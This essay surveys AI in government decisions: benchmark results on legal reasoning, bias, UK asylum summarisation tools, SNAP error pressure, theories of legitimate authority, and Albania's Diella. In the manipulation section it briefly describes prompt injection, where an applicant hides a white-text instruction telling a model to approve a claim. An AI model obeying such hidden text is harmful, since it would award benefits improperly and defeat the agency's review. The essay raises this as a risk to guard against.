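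### Reading the law

A model that reads statutes might notice that an agency's method conflicts with the law. This would not have helped much with Australia's Robodebt scheme, because the government's own lawyers noticed the conflict in 2014. AI may do more good for people who receive debt notices. They can now show a notice to a chatbot and ask whether the calculation is lawful, whereas few Robodebt recipients could afford to ask a lawyer.

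Chatbots can also misread the law. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) shows a Vermont statute on extended unemployment benefits that contains two earnings tests, one for benefit years that began before March 1993 and one for later benefit years. A system can find the right page and still apply the older test, which expired more than thirty years ago.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. They got 72% of the facts right on average but less than 40% of the legal reasoning. A judge who marked the answers warned that the work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully".

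The law professor Eric Posner got a much better result in an American experiment on deciding which jurisdiction's law applies to a dispute. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors, while the AI models applied the rules without a mistake, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* (2026). The two results are compatible because the Polish candidates had to write a whole judgment, whereas Posner's problem had rules that led to an answer.

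Many legal texts have no single right reading. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) had nine models turn ten provisions of European Union law into formal rules that a computer could apply, then searched for cases where the rules gave different results. The models split evenly on whether the AI Act bars police from using a system that sorts people by race from biometric data. Legal commentators disagree about this too, so neither half had made an obvious error.

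But an agency that picks one of these models also picks an interpretation of the law, perhaps without knowing it had a choice. Bovens and Zouridis found that discretion had moved from officials to the designers of software. With language models, some of that discretion moves again, to the company that trained the model.

### Treating similar people alike

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided an appeal in an invented war crimes case. Versions of the case differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, whereas the opposite was true of the judges.

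This is partly good news for people claiming benefits, because officials' sympathies can also work against claimants, as when Dutch staff gave smaller grants to girls. At sentencing, it would remove some of the mercy that Virginia's judges showed to young offenders. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the human judges it was compared with by changing its instructions, but failed. Like GPT-4o, law students had followed precedent and ignored sympathy, and Posner later asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges.

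A model can also err by applying rules too loosely. *JusticeAxis* (2026) scores AI judgments on a scale from rigid application of rules to discretion without any legal basis, comparing them with answers written by lawyers.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that models' sentences were closer to the average of a group of judges than the judges' own sentences were, and suggests that models can therefore sentence more accurately than people. That conclusion seems too strong. If three judges give sentences of two, four and nine years, the average is five, and software that always answers "five" will be closer to it than any of them. Nobody has shown that five years is right, and if all the judges are too harsh on one group, so is their average. The result does support the claim that models are more consistent than judges.

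That consistency has limits. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions came in families of four close variants. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to get all four variants right on every try. GPT-6.2 Astra did best at 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

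These figures overstate how often a model would misread ordinary paperwork, because Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong. But 73% of the wrong answers concerned images, and a lot of evidence reaches a benefits office as photographs of payslips and scans of old forms. Two people with the same earnings might get different decisions because one took a worse photograph.

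*LLMs in Court* reports that minor changes to a prompt could change the legal conclusions of GPT-4 and other older models. An agency can catch some of these changes by running every case several times, with the facts worded differently, and sending a case to an official if the answers differ. This method does not catch an error the model makes every time.

### Bias that depends on how people write

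A model that reads letters gets much more information about a person than a form would provide, including details that should not affect the decision. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that models give different factual answers depending on how the user writes. Its tests included questions about eligibility for 50 American government benefits, and each question contained all the facts needed to answer it. Leaving nationality out of the data, as Amsterdam did, is even less likely to prevent bias if a model can guess nationality from a person's grammar.

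*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found a different kind of bias. It compared people with 26 models on 25 questions about whether something was reasonable, which courts often have to decide. The models' answers generally tracked people's, but tended to favour the government and corporations more. The government is always the other side in a dispute over a benefit, so even a small bias in its favour would work against every claimant. The models also sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

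Bias is easier to measure in a model than in an official. Researchers can change one detail of a case and run the model again, which they cannot do with a judge, who would remember the first version. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) varies details such as whether the defendant has a private lawyer and whether the presiding judge is religious or has a million yuan in savings. An agency could run thousands of such comparisons before using a model on real cases. Amsterdam's experience suggests that correcting the bias will be harder than finding it.

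More capable AI also would not end the dispute over risk scores. Better predictions would reduce the conflict between different measures of fairness, as Chouldechova's formula implies. But even a model given a defendant's whole file could not reliably predict chance events, such as a meeting with an old friend that leads to a car theft, and its data on past crimes would still come from the same uneven arrest records.

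### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Language models could give everyone a clear letter of reasons at almost no cost, but the letter may be persuasive without describing how the model reached its answer. Posner remarked in his April 2026 lecture that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions", though his experiments did not test this. He also pointed out that human judges may similarly respond to sympathy and then write an opinion about precedent. Models learn from those opinions, so they learn the official version of how judges decide.

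How software reached a decision matters less when someone can check the stated reason independently. In one California case, a man lost his food aid because his unemployment benefit of $900 every two weeks put him over the income limit for a household of one. He can check the payment and the limit. If both are right, the decision is justified, however the software reached it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses this case to show how an agency might translate the facts and the rule into formal logic, which ordinary software can then check.

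Decisions about credibility are harder to check. Suppose a model rejects an asylum seeker's claim, and the decision letter gives two inconsistent dates in his interview as the reason, but the model would have overlooked the same inconsistency in someone from another country. Every statement in the letter is true, but it leaves out the role his nationality played. His lawyer could discover this only by getting access to the model and running the case again with a different nationality.

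Even true and complete reasons may not make an automated decision legitimate. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that any person or computer can put words on a page, and that supporters of AI interpretation have not explained what makes those words a legitimate reading of the law.

### Manipulation and appeals

Robodebt's software could not take people's arguments into account, even when they were right. A system that can do so can also be misled by what people submit. *LLMs in Court* lists "injection" and "framing" among the weaknesses of models used by judges. For example, an applicant might hide an instruction to approve the claim in a document, using white type that a human reader would not see.

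Honest persuasion may cause more unfairness than tricks like this. If a model responds to confident legal language, people with an adviser will get better results than people with the same facts and poor English. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) treats susceptibility to argument as a measurable property of legal tools. An agency could test for it by submitting the same facts with a strong letter and a weak one, then investigating any difference in the results. Human officials have this weakness too, but applicants might be able to practise on a model many times before applying, which they can't do with an official.

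AI could help people write appeals and could answer those appeals within hours. It might also detect when many appeals concern the same mistake. But a model that reviews its own decision will often repeat its original error, and a different model is not necessarily a good check. In the Polish exam study, another AI's marks differed substantially from the judges'. Officials in Australia's home-care system lack the legal power to change a bad result, and more capable AI would not give them that power.

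### What governments were using in late 2026

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses two tools built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in asylum cases, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a critical report by the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group. One tool has answered officials' questions about country conditions and policy since July 2025. The other has summarised asylum interviews for all caseworkers since April 2026. Formally, both tools only advise. The Home Office stated in its evaluation of the pilots that they "cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process".

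In the Home Office's pilot of AI summaries of asylum interviews, specialists checked every summary before caseworkers used it and removed 9% because of mistakes or missing information, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Since the rollout they have checked only 203 summaries, about three in every thousand by Illingworth's estimate, and 45 of those failed (Illingworth, 2026, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*). The two sets of checks may have used different standards, so the higher failure rate does not prove that the tool has become worse. But if 22% of all summaries would fail, and the tool summarised about 70,000 interviews in four months, caseworkers received roughly 15,000 bad summaries.

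A summary fails the check if specialists consider it useless for getting to know the case or give it a bad score for factual consistency. They also score whether it includes the most important facts, but a bad score for this cannot make it fail, so an accurate summary that omits the beating on which a man's claim depends might pass. In the pilot, summaries also did not show where in the transcript each statement came from.

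Asylum seekers would be best at spotting an omission in the summary, but officials do not show it to them or tell them about the tool. Applicants can correct the interview record, which helps less if the official relies on the summary instead. The Home Office says caseworkers still read all the evidence, and that the tool saves them 23 minutes per case. Both could be true, since a summary can help someone read faster. But the pilot measured the saving in time spent reviewing transcripts, so at least some of it probably came from less careful reading.

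The Home Office told WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that it monitors the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). It has promised updated evaluations. The independent inspector of borders and immigration is considering whether to examine the tools next year.

Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia are among the American states that have bought AI software to flag possible errors for checking in SNAP, the food-aid programme (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*). Other agencies use AI to advise or to gather information. Afane and colleagues report that Colorado has piloted tools for its unemployment officials and that New Hampshire is testing an assistant that collects more complete information when somebody first claims. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs say that AI will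 not replace the people who process claims. A member of Congress replied that some employees had reported incorrect information from the tools (Robles, 2026, *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*).

Many American judges use AI in some way, according to surveys that Posner cited. One federal appeal judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy and disclosed this in writing, though the answer did not decide the case. Posner thinks AI may take over decisions in private arbitration before it does in courts.

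Australia's Department of Social Services, which oversaw welfare policy during Robodebt, is more cautious. It says its AI does not deal directly with the public or significantly affect individuals, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*.

### Pressure to save money

Better software does not remove the incentives that made earlier schemes harmful. A new American law will make most states pay part of the cost of food aid if at least 6% of their payments are wrong. Their share could reach 15%, so a state that distributes $1 billion a year could owe $150 million. The national error rate was 10.62% in the 2025 fiscal year.

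AI could help reduce payment errors by catching a mistyped rent or an unreported change of job. The official error rate includes underpayments, and most errors are unintentional. But a state can also save money by demanding more documents until eligible people give up, a risk that a financial adviser raised in Blake's article. Software that can write a hundred thousand requests for payslips in an afternoon would make this easier. Whether it prevents errors or discourages claims depends on how the state sets it to handle people who don't reply.

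The same pressure affects human review. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an information technology official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts. As a model becomes more accurate, paying someone to check it becomes harder to justify, and that person gets less practice at noticing errors.

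### One mistake in every agency

When many agencies use the same model, a single fault can lead them all to wrongly refuse the same person. Suppose three benefit agencies each wrongly refuse 5% of eligible people. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will refuse only one in 8,000 of the eligible people who apply to all of them. If they all refuse the same people because their shared model misreads one kind of payslip, the figure is one in 20. Those people can't get a fresh opinion by trying another office, and an appeal body that uses the same model may uphold the refusal.

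Buying from different companies reduces this risk, but perhaps not by much. The 26 models in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* gave more uniform answers than people did. But the even split over biometric sorting by race shows that models can disagree sharply about a legal text. Agencies could treat such disagreements as a warning that a person should look at the case.

The usual reply is that a shared error is easier to find and correct. This is a good argument when the error is in applying a rule. If a hundred clerks misread a clause in different ways, each office makes a few wrong decisions and nobody sees a pattern. A model that misapplies the clause the same way every time produces thousands of similar mistakes, and an agency can correct the instructions once and rerun every affected case. To do this, the agency has to keep the documents and the model version behind each decision, and somebody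 has to compare appeals across agencies.

The reply is weaker for errors of judgment. If a model slightly underrates the credibility of people who speak through an interpreter, each refusal will look reasonable and rest on different facts. Only a comparison of many cases would reveal the bias.

Even an easily found error can last for years if correcting it would cost the agency money, as happened with Robodebt. The American kidney network, by contrast, searched for the patients whom a faulty equation had held back.

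A model that replaces a faulty one may fix errors in one group's cases but create new ones in another's. Before switching, an agency could run both models on several thousand old cases and have officials read every case where the results differ.

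## Could an AI system hold public authority?

If an AI system decided more accurately than officials, a government would have a good reason to use it, but the system probably wouldn't have a right to decide. Joseph Raz's theory comes closest to treating accuracy as a source of authority, but he attached conditions that a secret system would not meet. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, would accept an AI chief justice but wants a constitutional amendment first.

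Under present law, the authority belongs to a minister, an agency or a judge, and the software is their tool. The philosopher Seth Lazar doubts that this description will always fit. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), he suggests that one party very likely has power over another if it can substantially affect the other, could do otherwise, and is not under somebody else's effective control. The Dutch speeding-fine computers don't meet these conditions because they follow fixed rules and their operators control them. A system that learned its own way of deciding, and worked too fast for anyone to supervise, might meet them. Lazar thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT already exercise power over their users. But a system could have power without any right to it, as a robber does, and the harder question is what could make its power rightful.

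### Can better decisions create authority?

Raz called his theory the service conception because in it an authority earns its position by helping people act on their own reasons better than they could alone. The authority's directives must reflect those reasons, and they replace each person's own weighing of them.

Suppose a student has received too large a grant and already ought to repay the excess. If the agency's software calculates the excess more reliably than she can, she does better to pay the bill than to trust her own sums. So for Raz, the software's accuracy can help create an obligation to pay the bill.

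This works less well for other decisions. A defendant has no obvious reason of his own to serve five years in prison instead of four. Raz could reply that everyone has reasons to support just institutions, but then the court's authority depends on whether it is just, and accuracy is only part of justice. His test can also give different results for different people. An accountant who can calculate her tax more accurately than the software would owe its calculation less deference than her neighbour would, but a tax office has to bind them both.

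Raz's theory also separates two kinds of authority that are easy to confuse when software makes predictions. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, distinguishes theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A weather forecaster has only theoretical authority. Likewise, however accurate a COMPAS score became, it would only give a judge reason to believe that a man will probably be arrested again. Somebody with the right to sentence him would still have to decide what to do about it.

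Raz had an answer to Stone and Mittelstadt's example of the friend who wastes her money. Investing well gives nobody a right to manage her savings, and Raz's account doesn't imply that it does, because he also required that the matter be one where getting it right is more important than deciding for oneself. People may be entitled to make their own mistakes with their savings, but not with the speed limit on a shared road. But how a country governs itself may also be something its people ought to decide for themselves. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that Raz's main test fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. If a panel of economists could write a slightly better tax code than parliament, most people would still think parliament had the right to write it.

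People must also be able to form reliable beliefs that the authority is legitimate, a condition that matters a great deal for software. Placani criticises Raz's theory for this condition in *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, but the condition gives a sensible result in Eric Loomis's case. The weights behind his COMPAS score were secret and Wisconsin had not finished testing the tool, so he had no good way of knowing whether the score deserved any deference. Published test results might have been enough, even if the weights had stayed secret.

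### Volokh's contest for AI judges

Volokh would evaluate an AI judge by its opinions, regardless of how it produces them. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he proposes a contest named after John Henry, who raced a steam drill in the folk song. The software and, say, ten ordinary judges would write opinions on the same ten cases. A panel of experts would read them without knowing who wrote which. The software would pass if it persuaded the panel at least as often as the average judge did. He wants a different test for disputes about facts, using cases in which the organisers already know the truth.

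The software would begin by drafting opinions for human judges. If they almost never had to correct it, the court could promote it, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner and stops reviewing every brief. Businesses could try it earlier, in private arbitration. Volokh argues that if an AI judge keeps persuading us that its rulings are correct, it makes little sense to insist that it is bad at judging.

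The contest has an obvious weakness, since a persuasive opinion can still be wrong. Developers who train software to win will teach it what the panel likes, including any mistakes the panel shares. The panel also reads only the test cases, so it won't see a later case in which the system disbelieves an honest witness and justifies this in an excellent opinion. Volokh would say that human judges do this too, and that software only has to match them. That is fair if the errors are similar, but a single AI judge used across a country could repeat the same error in every courtroom.

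Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects to the method itself. Even if software accurately predicted how a good judge would decide, it would do so from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. A tenant could reasonably complain if she lost because the grammar in her case resembled that of losing cases. This objection is strong against software that only announces a winner, but weaker when the software gives reasons that fully support the result and that others can check. Many hard cases allow good reasons on both sides, though, and in those cases the tenant still has cause to ask what decided the result.

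Winning the contest would not by itself make the software a judge. Volokh reads the US Constitution as providing for human judges, so he thinks a change as large as appointing software should have the broad support that an amendment requires. He would rerun the contest every three years and might leave the most controversial constitutional questions to a human council. The quality of the software's opinions is a reason for the public to appoint it, but its authority comes from the appointment. Volokh is therefore closer to Stone and Mittelstadt than his title suggests.

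Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, also leaves lawmaking to people. He imagines a new democracy in which human legislators write the laws and a state-run language model, Judge.AI, applies them. People could ask the model for an opinion before they acted. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who want judges to follow the words of a statute, have to welcome this system. A shopkeeper would benefit from knowing in advance whether a contract was legal. But language models already disagree about what some laws mean, so whoever chose the model would settle questions that the legislators had left open.

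### Do agencies need new powers to use AI?

Agencies make most public decisions, using powers delegated by a legislature. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) argues that American agencies can use machine learning within existing law, including the rules on delegation, due process and discrimination. Officials would still choose the goal, and they would have to state it precisely enough for a computer to pursue. *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (Coglianese, 2021) adds that algorithms might prove "more faithful agents of democratic institutions" than the present system provides.

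An algorithm, however, optimizes for the goal it is given, which may not be quite what the statute requires. A law that grants a benefit to people too ill to work may not specify how many of them the software may refuse in order to avoid paying one ineligible person. The agency or its contractor may then make a choice that belongs to the legislature, as with the cut-offs for risk scores. Coglianese and Lehr make a good case that such a system can be legal, but legality is easier to show than legitimacy. They also want agencies to keep ways for officials to engage empathically with the public.

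Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron see automation as a crisis for agencies, whereas Coglianese and Lehr see it as continuous with existing practice. Stone and Mittelstadt summarise Calo and Citron's paper, *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), as arguing that legislatures delegate power to agencies because agencies are expert and efficient. An agency weakens its claim to expertise when its officials do not understand their own software, and frequent errors undermine its claim to efficiency. Houston's school district, for example, used a company's scores to dismiss teachers without knowing how the company calculated them.

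Better software could reverse this argument. A doctor can use a scanner expertly without being able to build one, and an agency with an excellent system might make better decisions than its officials ever did. For Stone and Mittelstadt, neither expertise nor accuracy can create a right to decide, but Calo and Citron's point still holds as a condition on delegated power. If parliament gives an agency a power because of its experts, and the agency then dismisses them, it is fair to ask parliament whether it would still grant that power.

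In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) examines four possible grounds for giving affected people a right to have a human decide their case: accuracy, a person's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for reasoned and individual decisions, and harm to others. He concludes that none supports a general right. People are always involved somewhere, if only in designing the system, so he thinks the real dispute is about when they should be involved. He also gives an example of how a preference for human judgment can do harm. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using effective software to find defective water pipes, and the people who took over found far fewer.

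Huq instead proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong*, a Psyche essay setting out his view, explains that this right entitles people to a good instrument, not a correct result. Courts would mainly review how the whole system performs. Individual appeals can even add errors, for instance if the parents who contest their children's low grades are wealthy and talk officials into raising marks that were right.

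A well-calibrated system can still confuse a widow's file with that of another woman of the same name. She needs someone to correct her file, even if such errors are rare. Huq's right is meant to address due process, so it can allow her a remedy, but reviewing the system cannot be the only one. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, and that this changes the nature of the decision. A calibration test will not reveal that a system is predicting the wrong outcome. Language models may reduce the reliance on countable facts because they can process a carer's description, not just forms, but somebody still has to choose the outcome to test them against.

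### Power that people can follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argued that public decisions lose legitimacy when people can neither understand them nor take part in making them, even when the systems involved decide well. He modelled this argument on David Estlund's objection to rule by experts, that knowing best does not make someone the boss. Danaher considered resisting such systems and finding ways to live with them, and was pessimistic about both.

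People should still be able to find out how a government decision was reached and object to it, even if hardly anyone does so. Most people who received a tax bill in 1980 had no idea how the office had reached the figure, but an accountant, a journalist or a member of parliament could have found out and objected on their behalf.

Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that reasonably competent citizens must be able to establish that those who govern them are entitled to do so and are following proper procedures. He imagines a town that lets a computer secretly choose 100 residents as litter constables and keeps no record of their names. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish. The town did appoint her, but she cannot show it, and Lazar doubts that her order gives you any reason to obey.

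The explanation is therefore owed mainly to the whole community, and only partly to the person affected. When an improper process produces the right result, that person may have no complaint, but the rest of the community does. Lazar thinks citizens need to know which rules the system applied, what evidence it used, whether a trivial change in the data would have altered the result, and who authorised each step. He does not expect them to understand the inside of a neural network.

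Critics reply that accuracy matters more than explanation when the stakes are high, since patients prefer a drug that works to one that doctors can explain. Lazar answers that trials can prove a drug works, that patients usually have reason to trust their doctors, and that doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. A benefits agency under orders to save money does not have the same interests as its claimants. Lazar also thinks people have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

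These answers leave one hard case. Suppose researchers had tested an opaque bail model as thoroughly as a drug, and it would keep thousands of people out of jail without more missed hearings. If the state refused to use it because citizens could not understand it, those people would be jailed for the sake of everyone else's self-government. Lazar accepts that a good enough result can outweigh his objection, but only if the state cannot get a comparable result in a less objectionable way. For risk scores it often can, because short formulas that anyone can read have predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS.

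Like Lazar, Stone and Mittelstadt emphasise democratic approval, but they deny that this requires voters to settle technical questions. A parliament authorises insurers and limits what they may do without setting each premium, and it could treat automated systems the same way. They also argue that an existing power does not cover every new arrangement. When a state brings in a company whose design choices affect who stays in jail, the company gains power that nobody authorised.

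This theory has trouble with legislatures that approve bad systems. Australian law requires officials to accept the home-care algorithm's result, so the algorithm formally has the kind of approval that Robodebt lacked. Stone and Mittelstadt can reply that approval determines only who may hold power, and that using it unfairly or carelessly is a separate wrong. They also treat democratic legitimacy as a matter of degree. A rule that legislators debated after seeing the error rates has more legitimacy than a formula that an official added later.

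### Who would answer for the decision?

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2024) considers whether AI should replace judges outright. He thinks the debate has paid too much attention to whether the results conform to the law and too little to the process, including whether anyone is answerable for the decision, but he does not conclude that AI could never replace a judge. Volokh regards a judge's oath and sense of responsibility as means of getting good results, and thinks we could do without both if software got those results another way.

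An AI system can give reasons and help correct a mistake, but it is hard to see how it could bear the consequences of one. Volokh's contest every three years resembles dismissal in that a court can replace the software, but the software loses nothing when that happens. The threat of losing office or reputation can therefore encourage care only if it falls on a person.

This need not rule out AI decisions, since a minister can answer for a system just as she answers for thousands of officials she has never met. But she has to be able to find out what went wrong. Robodebt used a rule that fits in one sentence, and it still took a royal commission to establish who had known what. If the method had been a model no one understood, every official involved could have claimed much more convincingly not to have known. Lazar wants a record that traces each decision back, through the people who authorised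 it, to the public. Without such a record, naming a responsible minister does little more than identify someone to blame.

### Taking the power back

Lazar compares public authorisation to consent, which people can withdraw. A legislature can repeal the law that lets a system decide, but it may not be able to manage without the system.

Suppose an agency has 4,000 officials who each decide 250 cases a year, a million in all. It introduces an AI system and keeps 200 officials to handle complaints. Ten years later the public discovers a serious fault and wants officials to take over the decisions again. The remaining officials can handle 50,000 cases a year, so one year's cases would take them 20 years. Parliament would almost certainly leave the faulty system running while it looked for a replacement. The system's continued use would then not be evidence that the public still approved of it.

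Lost legal knowledge may be harder to restore than lost staff. Volokh concedes in a footnote that relying on AI judges could leave far fewer people who know the law, and his contest needs such people on its panel. He expects scholars and activists would still learn enough to serve, but panelists who had never decided cases would be easier to impress.

Depending on an AI system for public decisions is more like depending on judges than on electricity. Nobody thinks power companies are illegitimate because states depend on them, but power companies don't decide who owes the government money. Judges do make such decisions, and no country could dismiss all of them at once either. But it can replace them one at a time from a large supply of lawyers who think independently. A country whose courts all ran on one model would have no such supply, and any other model it switched to might have the same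 fault.

The positions differ most on whether depending on an AI system is harmful. If the system's authority comes from its accuracy, dependence is harmless as long as the system stays accurate. If its authority comes from the public, a system that the public cannot remove is losing authority even while it decides well. The second view seems more convincing, partly because people who can no longer decide cases themselves would also struggle to tell whether the system was still accurate.

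### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. It would oversee public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). Diella began as a chatbot that the state's information technology agency built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI before Rama gave it ministerial rank, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026).

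The title had little legal substance. Albania's constitution allows only people who could stand for parliament to become ministers, which excludes software. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella. Authority therefore stayed with an elected politician, who could at most use the system as a tool.

It is unclear whether Diella has ever decided a tender. Rama told the United Nations in September 2026 that his government had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), which is much vaguer than the original promise. By then prosecutors were investigating the agency that built Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la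 corruption*, calls the minister a smokescreen. The investigation does not prove Sula's claim, and it concerns the agency's conduct rather than any decision by the software.

Rama could not have kept his promise even if Diella had worked, because the people who write a tender's requirements can still take bribes. If an official demands experience that only one company has, a system that cannot be bribed will correctly award the contract to that company and make the result look cleaner than it was.

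The dispute over Diella's face and voice shows who has to answer when somebody has a complaint. The actor Anila Bisha says she agreed to lend hers only to the digital assistant on the government's website, and that officials then used them for a minister. bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for ‘AI minister’* (2026) reports that she went to court. The defendants include the Council of Ministers, the agency and Rama, and she asked for Diella to be suspended until the final ruling, according to Tirana Times. A claim against Diella itself would have been no use to her, because it has no money to pay her and no power to take down its own picture.

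Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape the state's decisions. Prime Minister Edi Rama is legally in charge of Diella, Albania's AI minister, and could probably switch it off without delaying pensions. No Dutch government could switch off the old programs that settle most of the country's tax returns, even though they have never held a cabinet post.
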